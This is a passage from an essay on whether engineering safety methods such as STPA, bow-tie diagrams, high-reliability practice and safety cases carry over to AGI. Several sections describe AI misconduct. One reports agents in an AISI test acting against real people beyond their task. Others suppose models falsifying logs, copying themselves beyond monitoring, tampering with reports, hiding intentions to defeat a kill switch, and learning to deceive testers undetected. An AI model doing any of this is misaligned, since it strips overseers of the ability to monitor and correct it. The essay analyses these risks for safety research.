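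Chin's argument from the industry's habits is not strong either, since a careful industry can still be slow to change. The guide-word studies at Texas City repeatedly failed, which is evidence that people carried them out poorly there, but it does not show that STPA would have done better.

Chin did think that STPA might help in designing safety interlocks, which stop a system when certain conditions arise, and that Leveson's chapter on safety culture applied to any field. She argues there that a company should design safety in from the start, and that the quality assurance department is the worst place to put it because staff will then treat it as something to check afterwards. Workers also need a way to report problems, and managers need to act on those reports. Because organisations tend to relax their precautions when nothing goes wrong, somebody has to keep reminding them of the danger.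 SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, does this by periodically showing staff a video about the loss of the submarine USS Thresher.

### Linear and non-linear risks

Chin accepted that real-world safety may behave more like a complex system than like the linear chain in a bow-tie diagram. He still defended the simpler diagram because a more accurate model can be so complicated that people lose sight of what matters most.

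Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, later recommended traditional techniques for linear risks and methods like STPA for non-linear ones. Non-linear risks involve feedback loops, cascading effects or small failures that combine in unforeseen ways. He classes sudden loss of control, in which a single superintelligent AI takes over, as linear. He classes gradual loss of control as non-linear because it comes from many AI systems spreading through society until people lose their jobs and their autonomy.

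This division is not very convincing. Chin describes sudden loss of control as the result of a fast takeoff or of an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and repeated self-improvement is a feedback loop. The path appears linear only if the analysis starts after the superintelligence exists. Before that, developers still have decisions to make, and Chin's main remedy is for them to halt development when models come close to dangerous levels of automated research. People can fail to give the command "halt development", give it too late or cancel it too soon, so STPA is as suitable for analyzing it as for analyzing "withdraw the update".

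Chin's historical precedent for gradual loss of control also shows that a risk can build up gradually and still arrive suddenly. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, a large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off US share values in minutes, and prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour. As Chin points out, automated trading had taken years to spread.

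Leveson and Thomas regard chains of events as a subset of what STAMP covers, so they give no reason to avoid using STPA for linear risks. They also distinguish their system theory from complexity theory, which deals with adaptive, non-linear behaviour in nature and social organisations. STPA may be a poor fit for some of the risks Chin assigns to it, because its analysts need to identify who controls what. Nobody controls a whole economy the way a release team controls a chatbot. Governments and companies each control parts of it, often with conflicting aims.

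Chin acknowledges that his categories are subjective and that real risks are interconnected. His division may still help people decide where to start, since a bow-tie diagram is quicker to draw and may be enough for a simple path to harm. But the division is a poor reason to leave STPA out of an analysis of sudden loss of control.

### Hazard analysis in AI development

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. According to Mylius, Dobbe (2022) and Koessler and Schuett (2023) argued for doing so, and Rismani and colleagues (2024) conducted case studies of narrow AI systems, which perform a limited range of tasks. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss, though other systematic methods might find them too.

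A worked example can show that a method produces plausible causes, but a trial inside a company is needed to learn whether those causes are new to its staff and worth the effort of finding. Mylius proposed a trial in which one or two people would analyse a single danger, compare their results with the hazards the company's existing methods had found, and record the cost.

A method tested in such a trial in 2025 would have had little competition. Mylius examined safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had published in 2024 and 2025. They mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

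## Whether engineering safety carries over to AGI

In 2021, Joshua Achiam wrote on Twitter that AI safety would succeed if it adopted the best practices of other engineering professions. He counted himself among the people worried about human extinction, but called their wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later, he called for a specification of what an AGI should do, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. Achiam later led OpenAI's mission alignment team, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he has since left the company.

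Steven Byrnes replied in 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Before becoming an alignment researcher, he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not work directly on those projects and does not call himself an expert, but he saw how his colleagues worked.

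The engineers first established exactly what a device had to do and what conditions it had to survive, then built a model detailed enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. The model included the chance that parts would fail, which usually led them to add backups, safety margins and inspections. Their tests produced measurements to compare with the model, because a mismatch could reveal something they had overlooked, which a simple pass could not. Where possible, they ran a realistic full-scale trial before anyone relied on the device. All this required careful construction, thorough study of near-misses and staff who did their work correctly when unsupervised.

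This standard is stricter than anything in Chin's post, whose tools help people find and block dangers but do not require anyone to be able to predict how the system will behave. For engineering methods to make AGI safe without a breakthrough in understanding it, four things would have to be true:

- People can specify what the system must do, or at least what it must avoid.
- Tests and small accidents can teach people enough to prevent a catastrophe.
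- The hazard does not work against the barriers around it.
- A system can be safe even though nobody understands the AI inside it.

### Specifying what an AGI should do

Byrnes imagines telling an AGI to make $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company. Byrnes's former colleagues could specify exactly what a sensor had to do, which was to take measurements at fixed intervals, with limited noise, under stated conditions. Nobody could list an AGI founder's correct actions in advance, because it would be valuable for coming up with new business ideas itself. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, for example, the modern cloud computing business did not exist even as an idea.

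Some commenters replied that developers need to specify only the outcomes they don't want. One mentioned Leveson's methods and gave the example of a device that lightning must not strike. Its designers can treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent without listing everything else the device might do, much as analysts write a safety constraint in STPA. Another commenter pointed out that the law already gives human founders a detailed set of prohibitions, and that courts settle the unclear cases. But courts usually act after somebody has caused harm, which is tolerable for fraud but would not help if the harm was an AGI putting itself beyond the reach of any court.

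Byrnes had anticipated this objection. He argued that if developers want an AGI to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions, a smart AGI that is trying to get things done will find loopholes, however long the list is. If they want it to obey the spirit of the list, the single item "Don't do bad things" would be enough. He saw no reason why an AGI that reliably follows the spirit of 300 pages would be easier to build than one that reliably follows the spirit of that one line, and nobody knows how to build either.

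AI companies nevertheless write long specifications. One commenter said that writing them is a large part of safety work on systems like ChatGPT, and that they grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not rely on a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe" because its meaning in a given case depends on value judgements, which intelligence alone cannot settle. If that were the only rule, people would also have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers.

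This is a good answer to part of Byrnes's argument. Doctors can test a medical chatbot against "never recommend more than the maximum dose" and argue about the exceptions, but they can't test it against "don't do bad things" until they agree on what is bad. A long specification therefore helps people check a system, even if it does nothing to make the system follow it.

Getting a model to obey in new situations is still the harder problem, as OpenAI acknowledges. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Byrnes suspects that a useful specification for an AGI would describe its motivation instead of its actions, but he does not know how to write one or how to test a system against it.

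### Learning from tests and small accidents

Byrnes expects AGI to face a very large distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. Developers can run some tests safely, but no safe test will reproduce the first time AGIs spread around the world, invent new technologies and have a chance to make their own power permanent. Like the solar sensor, the system would have to work the first time.

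In *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, Chin answers this kind of problem by assuming a slow takeoff, with time to learn from each accident before a worse one. Byrnes considers the speed irrelevant to his argument. If people fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, he wrote, it doesn't help to test one with a tenth of the explosive power and then one with a fifth. Each successful test shows only that the danger, if it exists, begins at a higher power.

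Scientists on the Manhattan Project did have this fear. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer's personal views published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, recounts how they dealt with it by calculation. They understood the physics well enough to work out what a larger explosion would do. Smaller tests can help check such a calculation but cannot replace it.

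A slow takeoff would give people using Chin's method more time and accidents to study, but they would also need reason to believe that the next system would fail in the same ways as the last. The safety pyramid has the same weakness when minor and major accidents have different causes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so a long record of minor failures may be a poor guide to the worst ones.

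People do learn from AI accidents. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered its test designs. It resumed most testing within about two months. Chin had hoped for this kind of response. But these changes limit what agents can do during a test, and would not make a future agent less inclined to exceed its task where controls are weaker.

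In another reply to Byrnes, a commenter argued that engineers can make AI reliable at narrow tasks without solving the whole problem, for example by ensuring that a language model resists certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. The commenter said vehicle engineering is still worth having even though it does not solve every problem that vehicles cause. Byrnes compared this to making a car safe on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. He said that is better than nothing, but people are going to drive the car fast in cold rain, where even a single car may fail.

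He distinguishes reliability, which means doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness, which means continuing to work when the situation changes. He thinks language models are much more reliable than robust. His evidence is that despite years of work, nobody has made one that users cannot jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules).

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured something close to both properties, using measures taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For consistency, they ran each task several times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. For robustness, they divided an agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal rate. An agent that normally completes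 80% of its tasks, but only 60% when a database's fields are reordered, scores 0.75.

Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 15 models released over two years, large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable system will also be more dependable. They kept safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

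These measures support the commenter, since they give developers something definite to improve. But they do little to answer Byrnes, because reordered fields and reworded instructions are small changes that a tester can anticipate. They are closer to minor variations in test conditions than to the change from testing to real-world use.

Repeated testing can also make matters worse. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre, which the driver may discover only in an emergency. Developers sometimes put a model in a simulated situation where it has a reason to deceive them. If it does, the failure is evident and they can study it. If they then train the model to pass the test, it may become honest, or it may become better at deceiving them without getting caught, a risk that doesn't arise when a mechanic repairs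 a tyre.

### A hazard that can act on its barriers

Unlike leaking gas, a capable AI may look for gaps in a barrier between it and its goal. This is why Chin conceded in his October 2022 follow-up that his measures would fail against a strong AGI. He recommended them for weaker systems, which might still do a lot of preventable damage.

A barrier that works against accidents won't necessarily work against an intelligent opponent. A lock that stays shut while 10,000 people try random keys may open in a minute for a locksmith. Similarly, a barrier that stops 99% of accidental failures may stop almost no deliberate attempts to get past it. Having several barriers also helps less against an intelligent opponent, who will look for a weakness they share.

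Oly Sourbut's essay *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), named after Leveson's book, tries to adapt her framework to this problem. While at AISI in 2024, Sourbut modelled the risk of losing control of AI. He keeps Leveson's view that safety depends on a hierarchy of controllers, and says each controller must be able to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act.

Sourbut concludes that AI can in principle act on every level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it, which makes the problem partly one of security. The company running an agent monitors it through logs, but the agent might falsify them or copy itself to a computer that keeps no logs for the company. Lobbying might distort a regulator's decisions. The public might see the danger but have lost the economic or political power to do anything about it.

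In the medical chatbot example, the company could solve its problem by sending the doctors' findings to the release team. But if an AI had an interest in keeping the dangerous update in service and could alter the findings, a new reporting line would not be enough. The analysts would also have to ask who could tamper with each message and how anyone would detect the tampering.

Sourbut expects loss of control to develop through vicious cycles, in which one breach weakens the controls that might have stopped the next. For example, automating AI research leaves fewer people in a laboratory, which means fewer potential whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny, so a bad decision is more likely to go unchallenged. He also thinks AI could strengthen some controls, for instance by helping investigators trace which system took an action, but only if they can trust the AI they use.

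Observation is one of the controls most at risk. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

There is still a case for engineering, because security is an engineering field that already assumes an intelligent opponent. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought the right comparison was with building reliable institutions from unreliable people. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behaved well, they could help catch the rest. This is promising if the bad behaviour is scattered at random, but much less so if the AIs are copies of one model, since whatever leads one to misbehave may lead them all to do it.

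Another commenter proposed concentrating on the parts that engineers do understand, such as a switch that cuts power to a data centre and is isolated from every network. Engineers could make such a switch extremely reliable, but somebody would still have to decide to use it in time. An AI could prevent that by hiding its intentions, or make the switch ineffective by copying itself elsewhere first.

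### Safe use of AI that nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in dependable computer systems, make the boldest case for engineering. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that people should work on "safe use of AI" instead of trying to make "safe AI". They regard aligning an opaque AI system as an intractable problem. They would treat the AI as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check what it does while it runs.

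In a self-driving car, for example, conventional software might override the AI when the car gets too close to an obstacle. Engineers can understand that software completely even if they cannot understand the AI. If only another AI can do the checking, Bloomfield and Rushby want one that differs from the system it checks and can be shown to be more reliable.

This approach works when a checker can recognise a dangerous output without knowing how the AI produced it. A simple program can reject a dose above the legal maximum, but it can't tell whether an AGI's ten-year business plan would leave people unable to control the AGI. A checker capable of judging the plan might need as much scrutiny as the AGI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples range from cars, in which AI does one job among many, to general-purpose agents that can do almost anything a person does at a computer. They acknowledge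 that it is not easy to specify a correct result for those agents or to check for one.

They were less concerned about AGI because they considered its threats "remote". In October 2025, they wrote that AGI needs real intelligence and that the technology of the time was far from providing it. They preferred to focus on systems only slightly more powerful than those that existed then, and they called the attention given to long-term existential risks a distraction.

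Later evidence fits poorly with the claim that the technology has a long way to go, though it doesn't prove that AGI is imminent. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises a letter from AISI to the British prime minister that the government published on 29 November 2026. Anthropic told AISI that AI models now lead 26% of its research and development while people only supervise, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, agents working without human help complete almost half of research tasks that last several hours. The evaluation group METR estimates that this work has roughly doubled the speed at which the models improve.

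If AGI is close, external checks are still worth having, but the decision to set alignment aside is harder to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that even an improbable existential threat would require massive assurance, but they suggest a response outside the AI system, such as "coordinated destructive resistance". That is a desperate last resort, and it would have to work against an AI that could prepare for it.

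Their view is closer to Byrnes's than their conclusions suggest. They say almost the same thing as he does, that testing is not enough and engineers must know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. They and Byrnes disagree over whether understanding the guard can make up for not understanding the AI. It often can when the system has a narrow purpose. But with an AGI working in untested conditions, engineers would have to know that the guard will recognise dangers they have not thought of, and it is hard to see how they could know this without also understanding the AI.

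### The standard that engineering sets

In 2026, a systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines criticized both safety engineers and AI safety researchers on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The engineer argued that many traditional safety engineers either refuse to take AI risk seriously or underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume their methods will transfer cleanly. Many AI safety researchers rightly reject that assumption, the engineer said, but some also reject everything engineers know about assurance and governance. The engineer did not think engineering methods would solve alignment, but wanted AI companies to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The engineer also wanted independent experts to challenge those arguments and somebody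 to have clear authority to stop a release.

Some AI researchers already work on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that their work is less effective because it departs from many of the basic methods of safety-critical engineering.

Byrnes cannot see how to apply high-reliability engineering to AGI, but he still calls its practices the "bare minimum" for a system that must work the first time in a very new situation. This avoids the mistake that the engineer attributed to AI safety researchers. Byrnes thinks the task would be very difficult even with these practices and hopeless without them. He therefore accepts much of Achiam's standard and directs the criticism at OpenAI and its competitors, which he thinks lack the ability, culture and time to meet it, and mostly lack the desire too.

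MIRI's engineer gives an idea of how far away that standard is, saying that a well-run American oil company routinely accepts, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figure is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit.

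The comparison is rough because the survey asked about the whole future of AI, not one project or year, and the experts had no past cases to go on. But even if their estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would be far above anything a mature industry accepts, and the engineer believes that a mature industry facing such a risk would halt operations at once. He estimates, again very roughly, that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. At best, the two together would bring 5% down to 1 in 20,000, still about 17 times the risk Compton was prepared to take.
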